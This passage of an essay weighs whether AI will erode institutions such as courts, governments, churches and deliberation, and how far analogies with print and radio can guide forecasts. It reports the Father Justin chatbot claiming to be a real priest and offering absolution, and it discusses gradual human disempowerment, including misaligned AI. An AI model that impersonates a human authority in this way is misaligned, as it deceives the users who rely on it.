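Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. In the abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they seem to be comparing it with courts and universities as these should work. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the choice is between flawed help from AI and no help at all. Paul Horwitz, reviewing the exchange for Jotwell, suggests they could answer that ordinary weighing of costs and benefits is the wrong method if the damage would be catastrophic and irreversible. That would be a good answer if Hartzog and Silbey had shown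 that the damage is irreversible, but most of their examples concern systems that an agency could switch off. Horwitz also points out that respect for institutional roles was declining before AI arrived, so AI may only be speeding up the decline.

Their remedies are milder than their diagnosis. In an episode of Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed this tension and the case for tools built for one institution instead of general-purpose AI. If such tools can work, the danger lies in particular products and how people use them, which is a more plausible claim than the one in their paper's title.

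### Kulveit and colleagues on why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve ordinary people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people's labour. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even a dictator needs police who will follow his orders. According to the paper, this dependence helps explain why states built schools and extended political rights.

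They expect AI to become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role. Companies and states that insist on using people will then lose to those that don't. As institutions come to need people less, they will have less reason to look after them. When people lose influence in one area, they will lose it in others, for example when companies spend their AI profits on lobbying against rules that protect workers. People could end up permanently powerless even if no AI tried to seize power.

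Suppose a government collects 100 billion a year in taxes, 60 billion of it from people's work. Citizens threaten a tax strike unless the ruler restores parliament. The strike would halve the revenue from work, costing him 30 billion, and he thinks restoring parliament would cost him 20 billion, so he gives in. Some years later, AI companies pay 90 billion and workers only 10 billion. The same strike would now cost him 5 billion, so he refuses. The citizens have lost their leverage, though they are just as angry as before and no AI system has disobeyed anyone.

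Kulveit and colleagues give oil states as a real-world parallel, because governments funded by oil revenue can ignore their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so the timing may matter a great deal. In the example, the strike works as long as people's work brings in more than 40 billion. Citizens who won legal guarantees while that was still true might keep them afterwards.

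Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people who lose their wages can still own the machines. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if it does, governments can tax those wages. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people's hands. He doesn't see how presidents and heads of AI companies could lose control too, unless their AI was misaligned, meaning it pursued aims they did not share. He also thinks a gradual process would give people time to respond.

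This is a serious objection to the claim that *everyone* will lose power, but the tax strikers lose their leverage whether power passes to machines or to a few hundred shareholders. Ownership also depends on courts and police, which belong to the state that no longer needs the strikers. In the discussion below *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors adds that even loyal AI representatives might not solve collective problems such as an arms race. He says he isn't certain, because it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

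The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that these scenarios leave out conflict. He calls them technologically deterministic because every feedback loop in them makes matters worse and nobody organises meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but they argue that AI surveillance would weaken it. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will resist while their labour is still needed. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one way they could wait too long. An institution that treats human judgment as an expensive bottleneck delegates more decisions, its staff forget how to make them, and eventually nobody is competent to object.

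### The Habermas Machine

AI might also help institutions by making it easier for people to agree. Tessler and colleagues tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), using a system they named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question such as whether childcare should be free. One model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them so the system can choose which to show the group. The members criticise the leading statement, the system revises it, and they vote.

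In several experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants chose the AI's statements over a human mediator's 56% of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, but people who only read each other's opinions were not.

A 56% preference is a modest win, and the human mediators were fellow participants, not professionals. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, notes that support also tended to move towards the position that most of the group already held. Choosing statements by ranking may contribute to this. If three of five members slightly prefer statement A to statement B and the other two detest A, A still wins by three to two. Those two can object in their critiques, and the revised statements did include minority views, but the final version may still not satisfy them.

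People may also refuse to take part. Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. A group that reaches agreement through software may never learn to argue face to face, a worry Hartzog and Silbey share. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, researchers have done relatively little to measure how well such systems work.

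The experiment shows how AI could create common knowledge, since everyone in the group reads the same statement. But the model only drafts the statement, the members can reject it, and no government has to act on what they approve.

Organisers have used related tools outside the laboratory. In 2024 the Alliance for Middle East Peace combined language models with online discussion among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. This produced joint statements that at least 84% of participants on each side supported, though peacebuilders are easier to bring together than their governments. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted on about 4,000 proposals for its future, and a Google tool summarised the results, which were not binding on local officials.

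### Complaints, press releases and cover letters

AI can change an institution's paperwork without changing its rules or who holds authority. If a manager uses AI to write a refusal she would have sent anyway, only the paperwork is different. If she starts refusing the kind of people she used to accept, the rules have changed in practice. If nobody can overrule the AI any more, authority has moved as well.

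Paperwork has already changed a great deal. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) estimates how much of a large collection of text AI wrote or heavily edited, without identifying individual authors. Suppose people use "meticulous" in 1 sentence per 1,000 and a model uses it in 41. If the word appears in 5 sentences per 1,000 in a collection, the estimated AI share is (5 − 1)/(41 − 1), or 10%. Liang's method combines many such words. In tests on press releases where he knew the true share, its estimates were off by less than 3.3 percentage points.

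Liang and his colleagues estimated that by late 2024 AI accounted for about 18% of the text in financial complaints to a US consumer regulator, up to 24% in company press releases, and just under 10% in small firms' job advertisements. These estimates are two years old, and the shares have probably risen since. In all these cases, AI drafts the text and a person decides whether to send it.

Language models have spread unevenly among similar institutions. AI-written text rose sharply in peer reviews for several machine-learning conferences after ChatGPT appeared, but Liang found no significant rise in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. Peer review is one of the institutions scholars built in response to print. If reviewers paste in a model's opinion, editors can still overrule it, but they lose the independent judgment they asked for.

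Rules that depend on writing taking effort can also stop working when language models make writing easy. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, an online job market. Before language models, tailoring a letter to the job took effort, so tailored letters helped employers identify good applicants. The economists estimate that if letters no longer helped in this way, employers would hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers still decide whom to hire, but with worse evidence, and may respond with new rules, such as supervised tests.

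Software that claims to detect AI writing is a poor solution. Liang tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam, and the detectors wrongly labelled more than half of the essays as AI-generated. A university that relied on these detectors would punish foreign students for how they write.

### Mistakes in court

Lawyers' use of AI first became notorious in 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court cases worldwide involving such inventions. Judges can reject a lawyer's filing, so these mistakes mostly waste time and money.

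A mistake in a judge's own ruling is more serious. In *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk*, published in Reason, the law professor Orin Kerr argues that judicial opinions are exercises of formal government power, and that having a single judge sign them is just a convention. A ruling therefore binds people whoever drafted it. In 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases noticed errors such as invented quotations. The judges later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other.

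In Georgia the same year, a trial judge signed an order in a divorce case that the husband's lawyer had drafted. The order relied on two nonexistent cases, apparently invented by AI. The wife appealed, and a higher court cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. AI had only drafted text, but the judge's signature gave that text legal force until the appeal succeeded. The wife could get the order cancelled because she had a court to appeal to and someone to check the citations. A person without a lawyer might not have noticed the fake cases, which complicates Perlman's point about access to justice.

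Courts have mostly responded to language models by restating that judges must decide cases. A Colombian judge consulted ChatGPT in 2023 about whether an insurer had to pay for an autistic child's treatment. The country's Constitutional Court let the ruling stand in 2024 because he had used the answers only after reaching his decision, but it held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning. China's Supreme People's Court had told judges in 2022 to use AI's results only as a reference.

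Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no hearing, which can be used only if both sides agree. It evaluates the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and issues. The AI comes close to deciding the case, and its influence depends on how often the human arbitrator changes the draft.

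### Decisions in public administration

Harari's millions of AI officials are still a forecast, but governments already use AI in very different ways. Some of the most damaging systems were not language models:

| Case | What the AI does | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits, from 2013 | Gave applications a risk score, to select some for checking | Officials, who did not know why a score was high |
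| US Department of Veterans Affairs, 2025 | A language model marked contracts for possible cancellation | Department staff |
| British government's Consult tool, 2025 | Sorts the public's replies to consultations into themes | Officials, who can check the themes against the replies |
| US Medicare pilot in six states, 2026 | Helps private companies review requests for certain treatments | A clinician must confirm any refusal, and patients can appeal |
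| Albania's "minister" for public contracts, 2025 | Supposed to evaluate bids | The prime minister, who is legally responsible for it |

Hartzog and Silbey cite a claim that AI falsely accused 30,000 Dutch parents of fraud, which gives the software too much of the blame. The software selected applications to check, but officials made the accusations and demanded full repayment, often over small errors, under a very harsh reading of the law. The case still supports their argument about decisions, because an official who sees only a high score has no reasoning to challenge. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021, so voters and parliament could still punish such a failure, though much too late for many families.

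The veterans' case shows how weak human review can be. ProPublica reported that the model read only the first few pages of each contract and sometimes badly misjudged its value, in one case valuing a $35,000 contract at $34 million. The model marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation. Its role was advisory, but its advice determined which contracts staff had to defend. The department said that staff reviewed the marked contracts before cancelling any, and ProPublica identified about two dozen cancellations.

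European judges have recognised that a human signature can be a formality. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates scores for how likely people are to repay a loan. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a score is itself an automated decision, which European law generally restricts, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the bank manager in the earlier example always follows the recommendation on her screen, a rejected applicant can now argue that the decision was automated.

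AI can also draft rules. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and the councillor who had proposed it then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The ordinance was valid because the council had voted for it, and the council could repeal it by another vote. Having AI write a rule therefore doesn't automatically change who has authority, but it could if councillors got used to passing texts that none of them had read.

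Albania did the reverse, giving an AI system the title of minister without a minister's legal power. Its constitution makes no provision for a minister who is not a person, so the president's decree made the prime minister responsible for the system. These cases show officials relying on systems they can't explain, which is Hartzog and Silbey's concern. None yet shows what Kulveit and colleagues fear most, a state that can ignore its citizens because it no longer needs them.

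### Sermons, confession and fatwas

Religious bodies have accepted AI more readily for preparing texts than for performing rites. In a 2024 survey of American Protestant pastors by the research firm Barna, 43% saw merit in using AI to prepare and research sermons, but only 12% were comfortable having it write them. In February 2026 Pope Leo XIV urged priests in Rome not to prepare homilies with AI, saying that a homily should share the preacher's own faith. His advice did not change church law, and a priest who ignores it can still say a valid Mass.

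In 2023, ChatGPT wrote most of a Protestant service in the Bavarian town of Fürth, and avatars on a screen led more than 300 people through it. A theologian planned the event as an experiment, and it did not change any church's rules about who may lead worship.

Catholic confession shows more clearly why a convincing text is not enough. In Catholic teaching only an ordained priest can absolve sins, so absolution from a chatbot has no effect. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains church teaching, introduced a chatbot called Father Justin, which told users that it was a real priest and offered one of them absolution. Within days the organisation removed the character's clerical collar and the title "Father". A chapel in Lucerne was more careful when it put an AI Jesus in its confessional for two months that year, telling visitors that they could talk to it but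 not confess to it. Many of those who gave feedback described a spiritual experience.

A fatwa, a learned opinion on Islamic law, is easier for AI to imitate because its authority depends heavily on the scholar's knowledge. In 2019, Dubai's Islamic affairs department introduced an automated service that answered common questions about prayer. The department controlled the service, and believers could still take their questions to a human scholar. If believers come to trust a general chatbot more than their local scholar, he could lose much of his influence even if no religious body changes its rules.

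## How much the past can tell us about AI

ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so nobody can yet have measured what language models do to a church or a court over several decades. People who want to know usually reason from earlier technologies, in roughly these steps:

1. An earlier medium had a certain property.
2. That property produced a certain effect.
3. AI has the same property.
4. AI will therefore probably have a similar effect.

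Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024), a typical example, compares AI to the printing press. Anyone could copy Gutenberg's design, so within half a century every major European city had printers and no ruler could control the machines. Developers likewise release many AI models for anyone to download. The essay concludes that governments should regulate AI's effects instead of the technology, as Pope Leo X did with printing in 1515 when he required the Church's approval for every book published.

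The third step is only partly true, since companies keep many of the strongest models on their own computers. The precedent is also discouraging, because Luther circulated his theses two years after Leo's decree. Someone could use the same history to argue that governments should control a technology before it spreads.

### Finding the property that matters

In *AI is (not) the new*, the Google researchers Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) call comparisons like the one between AI and print "gestalt analogies". These convey that AI is important without specifying what AI shares with print, which might be cheap copying, a threat to existing authorities or the speed of change. The researchers suggest specifying where in human practice a technology acts, what principle it uses to organise things there, and the mechanism by which it does so.

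The telegraph's effects depended on where it was used. In newsrooms, it shortened the time between an event and the report, and encouraged brief factual dispatches. In commodity markets, it reorganised trade and gave rise to modern financial speculation. A comparison between AI and the telegraph is therefore too vague to be useful unless the writer specifies which of these uses they mean.

Technologies with different mechanisms can also share a principle. A library's card catalogue and an internet search engine work very differently, but both tell a reader where to find a source. By this reasoning, a search engine has more in common with a card catalogue than with a chatbot, whose language model composes a probable answer from patterns in many texts that the reader may never see.

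Qadri and colleagues distinguish between structural effects, which follow from how a technology works, and contingent ones, which depend on people's choices. They consider the printing press's ability to produce thousands of identical copies structural, but the split in the Catholic Church contingent, because the split also depended on translations into everyday languages and princes willing to protect the reformers.

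They consider the loss of provenance to be built into how language models work. A claim from a scientific journal and one from a chat forum can come out in the same smooth prose, so the reader loses a clue about which to trust. An encyclopedia also condenses what many people have written, but a reader who objects to a signed entry knows whom to challenge. They argue that having a model look up documents before it answers helps only partly, because it still rewrites what it finds. They suggest that in important fields a model should only help people search and summarise a fixed collection that others can check.

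Even for print, it is hard to separate the technology's inherent features from those that depend on what people do with it. If Johns is right that early copies often differed and that people had to work to make them uniform, then identical copies were partly a result of that work. Qadri and colleagues admit that the distinction is contestable. Models may be opaque because nobody can trace an answer through so much compressed text, or because developers have chosen not to publish their training data or pay for better ways to inspect the models.

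Their distinction is still useful because counter-examples can test whether an effect is structural. If people use a mechanism without getting the effect, the effect isn't structural. China has a long history of printing but had no Reformation, so religious upheaval isn't a structural effect of printing. Similarly, Grok replies publicly on X, so the worry that AI gives everyone a private answer is about how products are designed, not about a structural effect of AI.

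### Print, broadcasting and language models compared

The three media differ enough that each historical finding has to be considered separately. On copying speed, *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) estimates that a press produced about 3,600 pages a day, compared with 40 for a skilled copyist.

| Property | Print | Broadcasting | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | About a ninetieth of the labour per page | Almost nothing for each extra listener | Low, though every answer uses computing power |
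| Cost of composing | Unchanged, since someone still had to write the text | Unchanged or higher, since programmes also need performers | Very low |
| Message | The same for all readers of an edition, more or less | The same for everyone, at the same moment | Usually different for each user |
| Direction | One-way | One-way | Conversational |
| Owners | Many independent printers | The state or a few companies | A few companies for the strongest models, many for downloadable ones |
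| Speed of adoption | More than 120 European cities had printers about 25 years after Gutenberg's Bible | About 40% of US homes had a radio ten years after the first commercial station, and over 80% after twenty | 62% of people in one survey used generative AI three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared |
| Ability to act | None | None | Yes, when developers connect them to other software |

In Dittmar and Seabold's study of German towns, Protestant printing grew most where printers competed, so its growth depended on the number of rival printers as well as on cheap copying. This finding would apply best to AI if many rival developers produced models whose answers reflected different views. But the strongest models come from a few companies, which makes the evidence from radio more relevant. Radio changed votes and attitudes most when one side controlled what people could hear. AI could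 have similar effects where the government decides which models people may use.

Eisenstein's argument about corrections and Anderson's about newspaper readers both depend on many people receiving the same message, so neither applies to private conversations with a chatbot.

History offers much less evidence about AI's ability to write with little human effort, converse and act, because no earlier mass medium could do these things. But Harari's argument depends mostly on them. The best evidence about them is recent, such as the persuasion trials and the study of cover letters on Freelancer.com.

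### Famous media and forgotten ones

Even a comparison based on the right property needs enough cases. Writers on AI usually mention the same few media, such as writing, printing, newspapers, radio, television and the internet, which are famous partly because they mattered. Suppose upheaval followed five of these six, or 83%. If a historian found 14 more media that people had used and mostly forgotten, and no upheaval had followed any of them, the rate would fall to 5 in 20, or 25%.

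These figures are invented, but it is easy to find forgotten media that did not bring down a church or a government. From 1893, a company in Budapest read the news to subscribers over their telephones, decades before radio. In the 1980s, the French telephone service lent households free Minitel terminals, which millions of people used to shop, chat and look up train times long before the web.

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a related bias in lists of historical milestones. Someone once proposed adding Facebook to such a list, arguing that it was as important as the internet, but people in a thousand years may not have heard of either. Old events that once seemed important have been forgotten, while recent ones have not had time to be. This alone could make history appear to speed up.

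The 25% figure may be too low for AI because it includes obscure media such as the telephone newspaper, which few people ever subscribed to. We can reasonably leave these out, as long as we decide which to exclude by how many people used them and not by whether upheaval followed. Suppose 8 of the 20 media reached most people in their societies, and upheaval followed 4 of those 8. The rate is then 50%. But upheavals also happen without a new medium. If they occurred in 40% of comparable periods without one, a widely used new medium would be associated with an increase of only 10 percentage points in the rate of upheaval.

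The famous cases are also not independent. Newspapers needed presses, and early radio stations took much of their news from newspapers. The Reformation and the European witch trials involved the same continent, the same churches and the same printing trade. When every pair among *n* cases has the same correlation *r*, statisticians calculate how many independent cases they are worth as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

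Six cases with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 6/3.5, or about 1.7, independent cases. Nobody knows the real correlation, but six related cases provide less evidence than six independent ones. The Korean and Chinese cases are more valuable because they had little to do with Gutenberg, and they count against the idea that printing generally brings upheaval.

Reassuring uses of history have the same problem, because a list of transitions that institutions survived will look comforting if it omits the institutions that didn't. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that no past transition was a true "singularity", meaning a break after which familiar laws and institutions stop working, and that societies eventually learned to govern every one. His examples include the exchange of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492,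 which he says evolving states and markets absorbed. The Spanish state did absorb it, but the Inca state did not survive, and European diseases killed most of the people of the Americas.

### How long the effects take

Luther wrote his theses about 62 years after Gutenberg printed his Bible. In 1500, an observer could easily have concluded that printing was good for the Church, which was buying a lot of printed material. The lack of an upheaval comparable to the Reformation in ChatGPT's first four years is therefore very weak evidence that none is coming. But a prediction of upheaval needs a time limit. Without one, we could attribute any later event to the technology, even a war that began more than a thousand years after the Chinese started printing.

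Economists have found long delays between the arrival of some earlier technologies and their economic effects. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam, electricity and computing all had big effects on productivity, but that steam and electricity took a long time to do so. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, thinks AI is becoming a general-purpose technology, meaning one with many uses throughout the economy, and says that such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics gradually and at different times. Kishtainy (2025), in the International Monetary Fund magazine article *A New Industrial Revolution?*, also expects AI's full economic effects to take time. According to *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), broadband, mobile devices and social media took longer to spread than technologists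 had predicted, but ended up affecting more of life.

People are adopting AI much faster than Europeans adopted printing, but that may not shorten the whole delay before institutions change. Printers took about 25 years to reach 120 cities, and another 37 years passed before Luther's theses. If AI shortened only the first period, to three and a half years, the total would still be about 40 years. If both periods shrank in the same proportion, the total would be about nine years (62 × 3.5/25). The estimate therefore depends heavily on what caused the delay. Neither figure is a forecast, because cities with a printer and people who use a chatbot are not really comparable.

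Some of those causes had little to do with the spread of presses. Luther was born in 1483, so faster printers could not have brought his quarrel with the Church forward much, though somebody else might have started one. Radio, by contrast, could have effects almost immediately. RTLM went on air in July 1993, only nine months before the Rwandan genocide. Its listeners already owned radios, and extremists already had an organisation and a plan.

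AI is more like RTLM in this respect, because people reach it through phones and computers they already have. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* makes this point about voice-based AI, which doesn't need anything like the presses, paper supplies and publishing businesses that early printers had to build. Political parties and companies are also ready to use AI now, while legislatures are slower because they have to agree on new rules. Votes or sales will probably change before court procedures do.

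By Makrehchi's test, AI is following the older pattern if schools, labour markets and the law adapt within years, but not if they are overwhelmed within months. The courts have mostly kept up so far. Colombia's Constitutional Court, for example, set limits on judges' use of AI the year after a judge consulted ChatGPT. But judges can keep up with citations invented by AI more easily than with systems that make thousands of decisions a day.

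Extrapolating from a trend is no safer than comparing AI with print. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72%. In the United States it has reached about 92%. Modis had offered the figure only as a rough guide, but his method assumes that growth will level off, and smartphones later gave people reasons to go online that his data could not reflect. The historian Henry Adams made the opposite mistake in 1909, when he extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes about AI's long-run effects depend heavily on assumptions about how history works, which technical expertise cannot settle.

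### Choosing what to compare AI with

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…*, a review for LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI. He sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what unintended effects it has. The analogies include a parrot, a god, electricity and a nuclear weapon, but not the printing press.

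The choice of comparison can have legal consequences. American law protects websites from liability for much of what their users post. A court that treats a chatbot like a search engine might give its owner some of that protection, while a court that treats it as a source of new content might hold the owner liable for its mistakes. In copyright cases, artists have called image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders compare the generators to an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting and keeps only the measurements.

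Analogies influence people's judgments but don't fully determine them. In a 2011 experiment that Maas describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement than those who read about it as a "virus", though most people in both groups preferred law enforcement. Maas thinks that in one sense an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. He also warns that an analogy can attribute properties to a technology that it doesn't have. An analogy that does this is effectively wrong when used for forecasting.

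Media may be the wrong comparison if AI replaces most human labour. Garfinkel thinks the closest parallels would then be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) separates changes on the scale of electricity from changes on the scale of those two revolutions, because people use "transformative AI" for both. The comparison with those revolutions fits Kulveit and colleagues' worry about what happens when states no longer need workers better than it fits Harari's argument about stories. It also leaves only two cases, both of which took several generations or longer.

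Knowing that a change will be large may not help anyone influence it. In an earlier talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well. It is unclear what such a person could have done that would have had a foreseeable good effect today. Garfinkel points out that few past decisions have had lasting, predictable effects, although choices about major religions have lasted for thousands of years.

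This is a good reason to doubt plans for the distant future, but a weaker reason to ignore the next few decades. Englishmen who campaigned for limits on child labour in the early nineteenth century could see fairly well whom they would help. Someone who wants people to keep a right of appeal against automated decisions is in a similar position.

### Is AI too different from earlier media?

Some writers think AI differs too much from earlier media for the past to be a guide. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) argues that past technologies mostly changed how professions communicated their results, while AI can automate much of the creative work itself. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that writing and print extended people's reasoning without replacing it, whereas AI agents can draw conclusions from evidence for them. In *AI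 and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman looks to history for guidance but admits that this is a little odd, since a radically new technology has by definition never existed before.

The think tank ITIF takes the opposite view. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) holds that the evidence does not support claims that AI is unique, and argues on that basis against strict regulation. Critics have indeed greeted many technologies with the same alarm. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* reviews this record and finds that, despite the fears, writing extended memory and printing spread knowledge. But it rightly does not treat this as proof that the present alarm is false. Earlier false alarms are reassuring only to the extent that AI resembles those earlier technologies. ITIF also wrote before an AI model found the 3-SAT algorithm,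 which a printing press or radio could not have done.

Even if AI is a new kind of medium, it can still have the same kind of audience. People who accept banknotes or join protests still have to guess what others will do, whether a person or a machine wrote the news they read. Historical evidence about how people coordinate should therefore apply to AI, though evidence about authors and printers may not.

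This reply holds only while people do the coordinating. If Harari is right that AIs will run banks and deal mainly with each other, the audience will also have changed. The experiments in which groups of models settled on a shared name would then be more relevant than evidence about Luther.

Precedents for AI can also come from outside the history of media. From 1215, the Catholic Church required adults to confess to a priest at least once a year, and many priests relied on handbooks. Millions of people therefore received fairly similar advice in private, somewhat as chatbot users do now. The difference is that the rule was public, so people knew their neighbours were confessing too. For AI agents, the history of employees and officials who exceeded their instructions may be a better guide than the history of print.

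Jedlička is suitably modest in how he uses the printing press as an analogy. He treats it as one of several conditions that together helped bring about large changes, and uses it to think about how people might organise against AI, without claiming that history will repeat itself. Researchers can use an analogy in this way to decide what to look for, such as movements that spread their ideas much faster than their grievances grow, but they need evidence about AI to establish whether it is happening.
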